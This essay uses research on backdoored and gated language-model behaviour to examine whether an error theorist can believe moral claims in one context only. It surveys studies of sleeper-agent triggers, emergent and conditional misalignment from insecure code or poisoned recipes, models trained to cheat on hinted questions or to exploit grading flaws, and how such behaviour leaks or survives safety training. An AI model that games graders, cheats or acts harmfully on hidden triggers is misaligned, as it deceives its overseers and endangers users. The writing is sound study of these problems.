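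A disposition that is always active is less protected from further training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer many kinds of questions from a philosophy of impermanence, with the aim of making it less likely to harm people or copy itself elsewhere to protect its own interests. Later fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect lasted better if the original training included some of the model's own ordinary answers. One possible reason for its fragility is that an outlook meant for every conversation is relevant to almost any later training example, whereas a gated disposition is inactive in most of them.

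Confining a behaviour to one context would probably protect it less in a model that endorsed error theory only in philosophical discussion than in a sleeper agent. The "DEPLOYMENT" tag never occurs in ordinary fine-tuning data, but moral questions do, and so do some conversations about ethics in which the assistant takes moral claims for granted. Training on either would work directly against the error-theory answers. A developer could leave all such conversations out, but then the disposition's survival would be evidence only of how well it lasts when training doesn't challenge it.

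### Gated behaviour that nobody planted

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately confined the behaviour to certain contexts. In two others, later training did this without anyone intending it. Both concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

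Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) behaviour. They then asked it eight open questions, such as what to do about boredom or how to make money quickly. Sometimes they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, a harmless instruction that resembles the coding tasks. After 10,000 HHH examples, the model almost never gave misaligned answers without this prompt, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with it, about ten times the rate. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

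These numbers are very small. Dubiński and colleagues trained three models and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, or 2,400 answers per condition, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one. Most of them came from two of the questions. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with Alpaca data in place of the HHH data, so it is probably not due to chance. But the HHH training had also removed nearly all of the misalignment under the coding prompt. For comparison, GPT-4o models trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under that prompt.

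MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that much more of the unwanted behaviour survived further training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's models had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how their tasks were graded, and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just talking to a user.

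Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning produces both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular features of the training context, and that later safety training mostly reduces the general one. If so, the safety training helps confine the misbehaviour to contexts with those features, because its examples provide a contrast to the bad ones even though they come later instead of alongside them. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' case, the misbehaviour persisted roughly in the contexts that the safety training didn't cover.

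The split between chatting and carrying out a task is closer to the error theorist's situation than a secret tag is. Chatting and carrying out a task are broad kinds of activity, like discussing metaethics and selling a car, and nobody had to design a trigger to separate them. The split also gives some support to the claim that confinement comes about easily, although in both experiments a model first had to acquire a general tendency that later training could partly undo.

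### Erased, suppressed and untouched

Further training can leave a disposition untouched, suppress it, or erase it. An untouched disposition still appears with its trigger about as often as before, like the backdoor in the undistilled Llama-8B. A suppressed disposition no longer appears, but the model has kept it, and a change that does not teach it again can bring it back. The 70B backdoors after pirate training are the clearest example. If a disposition has been erased, the model would have to learn it again from new examples.

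Trying the trigger is enough to identify an untouched disposition, but if nothing happens, the disposition may be either suppressed or erased. One way to find out which is to train the model further. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in its evaluation. The researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on honest answers to such questions cut the cheating rate from 70% to 6% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen3-4B, both lower than before the models learned to cheat. A low cheating rate can mislead, though. A cruder method, training the model away from its cheating answers, brought Qwen3-4B's rate below 1%, but the model then got fewer than 1% of the hinted questions right.

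He and colleagues next resumed training, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a behaviour easy to reactivate. A method that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering had a more lasting effect in most settings, but not when the smaller model was retrained heavily on the cheating examples. Cheating that returns after training on unrelated problems is better evidence of suppression, because a model that sees cheating examples again may just be relearning to cheat.

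Few of the reported erasures are certain by this standard. Huang and colleagues call a backdoor erased if its trigger sets off the old action at most 5% of the time and does not set off the new one instead. In one model that had stopped responding to its original trigger, they still found traces of it in the middle layers, though such traces do not prove that the behaviour could return. The 2026 replication did not report any attempt to revive the one backdoor that HHH training had mostly removed.

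Conservationists need Errol's belief in error theory to remain intact in the seminar. After years of ordinary moral life, Errol should still be able to defend the dissertation there. If the belief had only been suppressed, Errol would sincerely reject error theory even in the seminar, and would accept it again without hearing a new argument once some unrelated habit had lapsed. Until then, others in the seminar would have good reason to think Errol had abandoned error theory.

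## How the behaviour spreads beyond its trigger

Conservationists also need Errol's belief in error theory to stay confined to the seminar. If it lasted for years there but also turned up whenever a friend asked him for advice, it would have persisted without staying confined. Leakage occurs when a gated disposition appears in contexts where nobody meant it to. It is separate from persistence, and researchers can measure it by varying the prompt and counting the answers that show the disposition.

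### Measuring leakage

A useful measurement should record, at minimum, how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, with near-triggers, and with neither. A near-trigger is a prompt that resembles the trigger but does not call for the behaviour. The rate with the trigger shows whether the model has the behaviour at all, and the rate with neither shows how ordinary the model looks. Only the rate with near-triggers shows where the behaviour stops as prompts become less like the trigger.

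Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested four kinds of near-trigger. For a model trained with the system prompt "You give reckless financial advice", one kind negates the prompt and another copies its form ("You give thorough financial advice"). A third reuses a keyword, as in a prompt about a driving instructor who teaches students to avoid reckless manoeuvres. A fourth stays close to the subject, such as a banker explaining investments to a customer. Their leakage score averages the trait over these four kinds, an irrelevant prompt about astronomy, and no system prompt. Because the average includes prompts unrelated to the trigger, it can be low even when the trait leaks badly under one kind of near-trigger.

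A near-trigger can also bring out a trait that fine-tuning had nothing to do with. A model told that it is a creative-writing coach will write more poetically whatever its training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore propose a corrected measure:

S(P) = [T(P) − T(N)] − [B(P) − B(N)].

Here P is the near-trigger and N is a neutral prompt. T is the rate of the trait in the fine-tuned model, and B is its rate in the model before fine-tuning. The first bracket is the near-trigger's effect on the fine-tuned model, and subtracting the second removes the effect the near-trigger had before fine-tuning.

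A prompt that nearly matches a trigger may affect a model in ways its answers don't show. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measured how far the two differed on other prompts. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on its trigger prompts, and 3.7 above on near misses. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a connection with the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. For that backdoor, the difference was 7.0 standard deviations above the average on trigger prompts and 3.7 on near misses. A trigger that combines two ordinary features may be harder to distinguish from near misses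 than one conspicuous feature, but this is only a single comparison.

### Poisonous fish and fishing trips

Leakage is easy to see in emergent misalignment, because the bad behaviour goes far beyond the training examples. Even in the original experiments with insecure code, the behaviour depended partly on context. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts suggested coding. They call bad behaviour that appears only with such cues "conditional misalignment", and they looked for it in models whose training data were mostly harmless.

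In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Recipes for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and recipes for other dishes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each training mixture. The researchers then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

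When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The researchers picked these three questions from the eight and sampled 100 answers to each, so the lowest rate represents only one or two answers. But the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern.

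The behaviour had spread in two ways. First, mentioning a fishing trip was enough to trigger it, although the harmful examples were all requests for fish recipes. Second, the model gave bad answers about boredom and money, although the examples taught only one kind of harm. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the triggered behaviour is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment and includes extreme views and deception.

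The behaviour was also less confined to its trigger in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% poisonous recipes, and more at higher shares.

### Code, classrooms and beginners

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless data that looked nothing like it, namely helpful answers to everyday chat requests. They then tested the models with the same Python-string prompt that later revealed leftover misalignment in their safety-trained models. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, this prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively, in every mixture up to 90% insecure code.

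More insecure code increased the average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt, but in GPT-4o the rate rose only slightly between 20% and 90% insecure code, reaching 25.0% at 90%. Not every question followed this trend. When the researchers asked the model to name one wish, for example, misaligned answers sometimes became less common as the share of insecure code rose.

The exact wording of the coding prompt did not matter. A template for a web application and a blank Python variable to fill in both raised the rate of misaligned answers, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it to a lesser extent. In a variant with DeepSeek-V3.1, the harmful data was bad advice about computer security, and asking for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner was then enough to bring out misaligned answers on other subjects. These prompts are harmless, but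 they resemble those that came with bad answers in training.

A stated legitimate purpose for the behaviour can become a cue for misalignment. Earlier work had found no emergent misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test but added similar classroom language to the questions, including a statement that the request was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these questions, and to almost none without the added language. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

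### Prompts that say the opposite

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties an unwanted behaviour to a prompt, so that prompt should bring the behaviour back. A surprising number of other prompts also bring it back.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told it to be honest or seek the truth, and especially often when told not to worry about offending people. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

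Another experiment mixed 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, into 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 answers shared a distinctive format. A model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never showed the persona without a system prompt, but claimed to be Hitler nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Those nine also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, and under some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

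Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. In models trained without inoculation, the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69%, so its effect on the inoculated models cannot be due only to its resemblance to their inoculation prompt.

A different inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have done, restricted the persona to a much narrower range of prompts. The persona returned only with that prompt or close paraphrases, and removing "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped it from returning. Yet some prompts that did not bring back the persona still increased misaligned answers. One part of what a model has learned can therefore appear with only a few prompts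 while another appears with many, so measuring a single behaviour may give a misleadingly simple result.

### Training on the model's own answers, and on reasoning

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes to the training data that reduced conditional misalignment. Both experiments used confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt explicitly told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and to be truthful and helpful about everything else.

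In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers written either by itself or by Qwen3-32B. The researchers discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", so that GPT-4.1 would still have something to learn from its own answers. Under the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After it was trained on its own answers, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt or reversed its meaning no longer had any effect. One explanation is that a model's own answers are already probable given the prompt, so training has less to change. In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable for the model. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, and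 even GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more than a tenth of the time under a prompt that explicitly asked for truthfulness outside trivia.

In the other experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning. When the training examples included the reasoning, 3.1% of DeepSeek's later answers were misaligned under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the examples, and 18.4% when Qwen had written its answers without reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning supplies a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. This can account for only part of the improvement, since the rate stayed well below 18.4% even with the reasoning removed. The researchers think the empty reasoning section left in those examples may have had some effect. Answers written after reasoning may also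 differ in relevant ways from answers written without it.

If the explanation is right, it is encouraging for the error theorist. Training examples could include the reason for denying that anything is morally wrong, which is that someone has asked a philosophical question about moral properties. That would at least give the model a better cue for the denial than the vocabulary of the conversation.

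### Attempts at a cleaner boundary

When a trigger is made of ordinary words, many other prompts can also set off the behaviour, perhaps because those words have many associations. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by adding a token with no prior meaning to the model's vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that described AI systems misbehaving in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and behaving well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt that contained the token.

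Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time and was misaligned on other tests 17% of the time. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but without the documents or the new token. However, the behaviour was not fully confined to the token. The researchers told the model in ordinary words, without the token, that it was in one of three modes.

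| Mode named in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all four prompts had given 0% and 2%. By the corrected measure of Riché and colleagues, the word "quarantine" therefore has a strength of 30 percentage points for harmful advice. The word undoes most of the method's benefit. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the documents could give the token a meaning only by connecting it with words the model had already learned.

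O'Brien and colleagues also trained models by trial and error, rewarding them both for dangerous advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Formatting instructions then partly brought out the misalignment even without the token, although they have nothing to do with quarantine. Negating the prompt that contained the token, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still triggered the behaviour. Adding more documents did not reliably reduce misalignment, which was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. This may be because the descriptions of bad behaviour came to outweigh the statements restricting it to one mode. The method worked less well in both a smaller and a larger model, and after the ordinary fine-tuning it did not outperform plain inoculation prompting.

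Dymkiewicz and colleagues keep the trigger in ordinary language. They spread clean examples, which lack the unwanted trait, over varied prompts, and call this stratified inoculation. In the main experiments, 5% of the available examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. In the table below, leakage is the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give rates of emergent misalignment.

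| Harmful advice about | Leakage, plain inoculation | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, clean data only | Misaligned, plain | Misaligned, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finance | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| medicine | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 29.3% | 10.6% |
| extreme sports | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 11.0% | 2.1% |

Similar scores in the stratified column reflect different amounts of remaining leakage. A model trained only on clean examples about extreme sports scores 30.1, so stratified inoculation removed nearly all the leakage that the harmful examples had caused in that subject, but considerable leakage remained in finance. In all three subjects, prompts that copied the form of the inoculation prompt caused the most leakage.

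The same researchers made the trigger more specific by adding a password. The harmful examples contained the inoculation prompt and the correct password, and some of the clean examples contained the same prompt with a wrong password. After training, even the most effective wrong or altered password brought out much less of the trait than the correct one. This supports the claim that confinement is possible, since training can evidently teach a model to distinguish very similar prompts, though philosophical discussion has no such password to mark it.

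Riché and colleagues gated an unwanted trait with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model, instead of with text. They trained one adapter to produce the trait and froze it. With that adapter attached, they trained a second on data that showed both the unwanted trait and a wanted one, then discarded the first. The second adapter had less of the unwanted trait to learn because the first already supplied it.

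In three experiments where inoculation prompting left models showing the unwanted trait in response to prompts resembling the trigger, the basic version of this method created no such triggers. An automated search through long conversations also found none. Two more elaborate versions, which let training adjust the strength of the first adapter's effect, kept more of the wanted trait but brought back some of these triggers. Explicit requests could still bring out the unwanted trait with all three versions.

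This clean boundary doesn't fully match the error theorist's case, though, because it comes from leaving the trait out of the final model as far as possible, whereas Errol must still believe error theory in the seminar. Someone could reattach the first adapter for philosophical discussions, but then that person would decide when the belief was active, and conservationists need the believer's own mind to do that.

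### A philosophical question during a practical decision

Suppose an error-theoretic model has told the seller of the car with faulty brakes that hiding the fault would be wrong. The seller replies, "But is anything really wrong?"

This message uses the language of a metaethics seminar but is about a practical decision. The designer may want the model to treat it as an everyday conversation, since Olson recommends moral belief in everyday life. But if the phrase "really wrong" appeared only in the philosophical training examples, the model might respond to the phrase instead of the setting, as the results with Python strings and explanations for beginners suggest. Including messages like this one among the everyday training examples would help, but the designer would first have to think of them.

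If the behaviour spreads beyond its trigger, the model might only say that nothing is morally wrong, and still refuse to hide the fault because the buyer might be killed. Only the assertion would have leaked, which would be fairly harmless. It would be much worse if the model also wrote the misleading advertisement. Error theory does not recommend this, but the fish recipes had nothing to do with making money either. A model trained to deny that anything is morally wrong might also learn to act as if nothing mattered.

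How likely this is may depend on what the model associated with such denials beforehand. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the trained behaviour with misalignment. This fits their experiments, in which the Hitler persona came back most strongly and the wrong trivia answers had the weakest effect. Fictional characters who say that nothing is morally wrong are often about to do something terrible, while philosophers who say it in journals usually go on to discuss Mackie's arguments. It is hard to guess which association would be stronger in a given model.

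To find out, one could ask the question in a seminar and in the conversation about the car, and compare both with a car conversation that doesn't include it. For each, one would count separately how often the model denies that anything is wrong and how often it agrees to conceal the fault, and correct for the original model's answers. Another useful test would have the seller say, "Leave philosophy out of it. Would it be wrong?" A human adviser would take this as a request for an ordinary moral judgment, but a model whose gate depended on the word "philosophy" might reply that nothing is wrong.

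## What it takes to believe something in one context only

When the seller says "Leave philosophy out of it" and the model answers that hiding the fault would be wrong, its training has worked as intended. Whether the model believes its answer is a separate question. The backdoor experiments confine behaviour to one context, and philosophers disagree about how much of belief is behaviour and about which contexts count in deciding whether someone believes something.

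An error-theoretic model with no leakage between contexts would affirm that killing is wrong in everyday conversations, act accordingly, and deny it in the metaethics seminar. Even if language models can have beliefs, which is a separate dispute, whether this model believes that killing is wrong depends on the theory of belief one accepts.

### Joyce and the most critical context

Joyce's account comes from *The Myth of Morality* (2001), which Jaquet and Naar quote. It ranks contexts by how critical they are. One context is more critical than another if people in it scrutinize and question the kind of attitude they hold in the other, and not the reverse. People debating abortion assume that the question has a right answer. In metaethics they question that assumption, whereas nobody debating abortion is thereby questioning metaethics, so the seminar is the more critical context. Joyce then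 gives these conditions:

- Someone believes a claim only if they have assented to it in their most critical contexts and would do so again.
- Someone make-believes a claim only if they would assent to it in some contexts, but in their most critical contexts have assented to its denial and would do so again.

In its most critical context, the gated model denies that killing is wrong. On Joyce's account, it therefore does not believe that killing is wrong but only make-believes it, no matter how often it says so in everyday conversations. Joyce's "only if" gives necessary conditions, and Joyce told Jaquet and Naar that these describe one crucial difference between belief and make-believe without fully defining either. But failing a necessary condition for belief is enough to rule it out.

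Error theory passes the same test at all times, because even while the model is helping someone sell a car, it would still assent to error theory if it were in the seminar. On this account, the model does have a belief that it doesn't act on outside the seminar, as the argument from backdoored models concludes, but it holds that belief in every setting and only assents to it in the seminar.

The account is hard to apply to a model for two reasons. First, it depends on what someone has already assented to, and a newly trained model may never have taken part in a seminar. Such a model would neither believe nor make-believe that killing is wrong until someone asked it, even though the conversation that settled the matter would not change its weights. Second, and more seriously, the "DEPLOYMENT" tag puts a sleeper agent in a different context but not a more critical one, because the model does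 not question anything there. If a model recites "nothing is wrong" whenever the word "metaethics" appears, the seminar may be no more critical a context than the one the tag creates. For Joyce's verdict to apply, the model would have to learn to examine moral claims in the seminar as well as reject them.

### Olson's case for real moral belief

Olson thinks that people can have beliefs that would not survive their most critical contexts. Apart from the politician's speech, his examples are philosophical theories that seem to depend on this. According to Pascal's wager, people should believe in God and live accordingly, even if they ought to deny God's existence when doing philosophy. Some utilitarians say that people should believe in daily life that killing is always wrong, and disbelieve it when they do ethical theory. Both recommendations may be bad, but they do not seem confused. If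 belief required assent in the most critical context, following them would mean believing something while not believing it.

Olson also has to explain why anyone should want false beliefs. Joyce argues that true beliefs are generally more useful, and gives the example of someone running from two lions. One lion gives up, the runner concludes that both have, and the other lion catches the runner. In reply, Olson cites the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown, who concluded in 1988 that inflated views of oneself and unrealistic optimism seem to help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. Jaquet and Naar add that the lion example doesn't support Joyce's argument, since a runner who only make-believes that the lions have gone will stop running too. Similarly, if the model carries "nothing is wrong" over into the conversation about the car, the buyer is in as much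 danger whether the model believes it or only make-believes it.

Joyce has two further worries about keeping beliefs one takes to be false. The first is that they need support from other false beliefs. Olson answers that error theory is not a moral claim, and that Joyce accepts that moral conclusions never follow from non-moral premises. Jaquet and Naar answer Olson with an inference. If error theory is true, no claim that ascribes a moral property is true. So it is not true that lying is wrong, and therefore lying is not wrong. One can accept this inference and still hold that no *positive* moral claim, such as "lying is wrong", follows from non-moral facts. An error theorist who draws the inference will then feel some strain in believing that lying is wrong.

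The second worry is that tolerating inconsistency in one area will weaken the intellect generally. Olson doubts this, since someone might believe in free will for practical reasons and still be strict about mathematics. Jaquet and Naar rightly treat the question as empirical. The poisonous fish recipes suggest some caution, at least about models, although they taught harm rather than inconsistency.

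Machuca raises a different objection, that Olson confuses something seeming true with believing it. Olson compares moral belief to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, and says that in unreflective moments we may believe that one is longer. But a person who says that a stick in water appears broken need not believe that it is. News of a massacre could likewise make the killings seem wrong to an error theorist who never stops believing that nothing is wrong. The error theorist's behavior afterward will not settle whether they held a moral belief, because Machuca allows that anger and pity can move people to condemn the killings and act accordingly without one.

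### Whether the two views differ only in name

Jaquet and Naar suspect that Olson and Joyce are recommending the same thing. Both want error theorists to deny moral claims when thinking most critically and affirm them in everyday life. Olson calls the everyday attitude belief, while Joyce calls it make-belief. Olson's conservationism is a real alternative only if it has a notion of belief that excludes Joyce's make-belief.

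Joyce's make-beliefs can motivate people, though conservationists might say that only beliefs do. Someone who thinks "I must do fifty sit-ups" may do exactly fifty, while admitting on reflection that roughly fifty would be enough. On Joyce's account, they only make-believe that the number has to be fifty, yet this make-belief makes them do the last few.

Conservationists might also say that belief is more serious than make-believe, because make-believers occasionally remind themselves that what they are saying is false. Jaquet and Naar reply that people absorbed in a film often have no tendency to do this, and that fictionalists can recommend a moral make-believe without such reminders. Fictionalism may have moved closer to Olson's view. In *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism*, Joyce (2024) models fictionalism on the "suspension of disbelief" and on self-distraction,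 the idea that people reach some goals only by keeping their minds off them. An error theorist who succeeds in this looks a lot like one who compartmentalizes.

Conservationists could instead tell error theorists to keep affirming moral claims in some of their most critical contexts. This would differ from fictionalism, but Jaquet and Naar find it too implausible to take seriously.

Machuca's unexpected question, whether the moral claim someone has just made is true, seems to offer a way out. Imagine two models that both tell the seller that hiding the fault would be wrong. When the seller asks whether that is true, one says yes and the other says that, strictly speaking, it is not. The models then differ in their behavior, not just in how we describe them. But the question needs careful wording. Jaquet and Naar count even reminding oneself of error theory as entering a critical context,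 so a solemn question about truth might create such a context, and a "no" would then be compatible with conservationism. "Are you sure?" might be a better test, since people ask it about directions and train times without starting a philosophical discussion.

Olson presumably wants the model that says yes. On Joyce's account, both models only make-believe that hiding the fault is wrong, because both deny it in the seminar. But fictionalists could also recommend the model that says yes. If they do, they and Olson disagree only about whether to call its attitude belief or make-believe. Whether a model can be like this is still a substantive question, whichever word one uses.

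### Attitudes that do not respond to the evidence

A more basic objection to calling the everyday attitude a belief is Suikkanen's point that beliefs must respond to evidence, which several theories of belief support. For Michael Smith, this responsiveness separates beliefs from desires. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when you see that it is not, while a desire for rain tends to remain. For Lloyd Humberstone, believing something involves a background intention to have the attitude only if its content is true. Donald Davidson held that we can interpret other people only by assuming that they are broadly rational. Suppose a biologist sees a black swan and says that this is sufficient reason to think not all swans are white. Suikkanen argues that if the biologist might still believe they are all white, we could no longer tell what the biologist believes.

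Some less demanding theories of belief say that a person who thinks the evidence against a belief is sufficient *ought* to give it up, but that a belief someone stubbornly keeps is still a belief. Suikkanen replies that something must explain why this norm applies to beliefs and not to hopes or daydreams. The obvious explanation is an intention like the one Humberstone describes. But error theorists cannot consistently attribute that intention to everyone while recommending that people choose their moral attitudes for the benefits those attitudes bring.

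If the moral judgments that error theorists keep are not beliefs, that undermines error theory, which starts from the claim that moral judgments are beliefs.

The gated model's everyday judgments respond to some evidence. If the seller says that a mechanic repaired the brakes this morning, the model withdraws its objection. Mackie's arguments do not lead it to withdraw the objection, although it accepts those arguments in the seminar. Suikkanen considers attitudes of this kind and finds them too much like make-belief. A reader's opinion of Anna Karenina also changes with how she treats her husband, but the reader still does not believe that she exists.

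In a note, Suikkanen suggests that a defender of compartmentalization might say a belief only has to give way while the person is considering the evidence against it. During the seminar, an error theorist would then stop believing that torture is wrong, but would believe it again on seeing a picture of torture. The gated model behaves the same way. Suikkanen doubts that what returns is a belief, since it might be only an intuition that inclines people towards one. This would be an odd description of the gated model, because its everyday judgment returns complete, along with the model's usual conclusions and refusals.

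Writing as an error theorist in *The belief problem for moral error theory*, Kalf (2019) mainly replies that Suikkanen has misunderstood the order of events. Convinced error theorists first give up their moral beliefs, as the evidence requires. Only then do they ask what to do about morality, and those who choose conservationism take up moral beliefs again by deliberately insulating them. This order explains how they first responded to the evidence, but not why the attitudes they take up later are beliefs, since those attitudes persist alongside evidence that the same people still accept in the seminar. One could train a model in Kalf's order, teaching it error theory for every context and then restoring its everyday moral judgments. If it ended up with the same dispositions as a model that had learned both at once, it would be strange to say that only one of them had moral beliefs.

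Kalf also replies that beliefs may need only a disposition to give way to evidence, and that this disposition may rarely show itself. Even if 98 out of 100 error theorists never lost their moral beliefs, enough pressure could still make them do so. Suikkanen had already considered this and posed a dilemma. A weak disposition to give way does not distinguish beliefs from hopes, since people also abandon their childhood dreams when they see that these will never come true. But error theorists would hardly be free to keep their moral beliefs if the disposition were strong. Kalf defends what he calls the strong option, but he seems to have reversed the terms. He uses "strong" for a disposition to *keep* the belief, so his view is the one Suikkanen calls weak, and the problem about hopes remains.

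Kalf also raises a harder question for conservationists. If insulation keeps people from accessing error theory in practical life, it is unclear how they could access it in the seminar. If they can access it there, one would expect them to access it when they are tempted to steal. The backdoored models are useful here because the German-speaking one shows that a disposition can be available in one context and stay inactive in another. But the leakage experiments suggest that Kalf's worry is often justified when the trigger is less distinctive than a name.

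### Maps, atlases and access tables

Fragmentation theories drop the assumption that all of a person's beliefs guide everything the person does. The idea goes back to David Lewis's 1982 paper "Logic for Equivocators", which Egan (2021) discusses at length in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan describes how Lewis might have behaved with these beliefs. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is walking on Nassau Street, but along the tracks if he is on the train. He always treats the street and the railway as parallel, and walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

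Egan argues that Lewis acts on one consistent picture of Princeton when he is on the street and on another when he is on the train. As Lewis wrote of such a body of beliefs, "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Egan objects to describing Lewis as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, because someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible layout might choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometries, and Lewis does neither. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, prefers the image of an atlas, from which a person uses different maps on different occasions.

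The gated model would have an everyday map and a seminar map. The two match on most things, including that faulty brakes kill people and that buyers resent being deceived, just as both of Lewis's maps show the street and the railway as parallel, but they differ on whether anything is morally wrong. Of these accounts, this one makes it easiest to infer a confined belief from a confined cluster of dispositions.

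An account of someone's beliefs has to specify which belief guides them on which occasion. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not fails to distinguish her from a second witness, who picks out beardless men and describes a bearded one to the artist. Elga and Rayo therefore use an "access table", which lists the information available to someone for each kind of task. The distinction matters for models too. A model that denied morality in the seminar and defended it when advising people selling cars would "believe both", and so would a model that did the reverse, but the second would be a much worse adviser.

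Access tables don't specify how a mind makes the information available. Elga and Rayo left this out deliberately so that creatures with very different brains can have the same information. We can therefore draw up a table for a language model without first deciding whether anything inside it resembles a sentence or a map.

The table would also need separate rows for what the model says about morality and what it agrees to do, because the two can differ within one context. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player gives other players sincere but terrible advice while playing an excellent game. One body of information guides the player's advice while another guides the play. Similarly, in a single reply in the seminar, a model might deny that anything is morally wrong and yet refuse to help a student cheat.

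But a table with enough rows can fit any behaviour, and then it explains nothing. Egan says there should be something a subject could do that would make it inappropriate to explain its behaviour by beliefs. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture a subject's rational dispositions but broad enough to show a pattern. Suppose we added a row for the sleeper agent on which it has the information that it hates the user when it sees the "DEPLOYMENT" tag. That row would account for only one repeated phrase. A row for error theory would be worth having if the claim that nothing has moral properties explained many different things the model did in the seminar, such as rejecting an unfamiliar argument that assumed lying to be wrong. Even with sensible rows, the approach simplifies a good deal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation promising as an explanation of why people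 miss the consequences of what they know, but still "a crude simplification".

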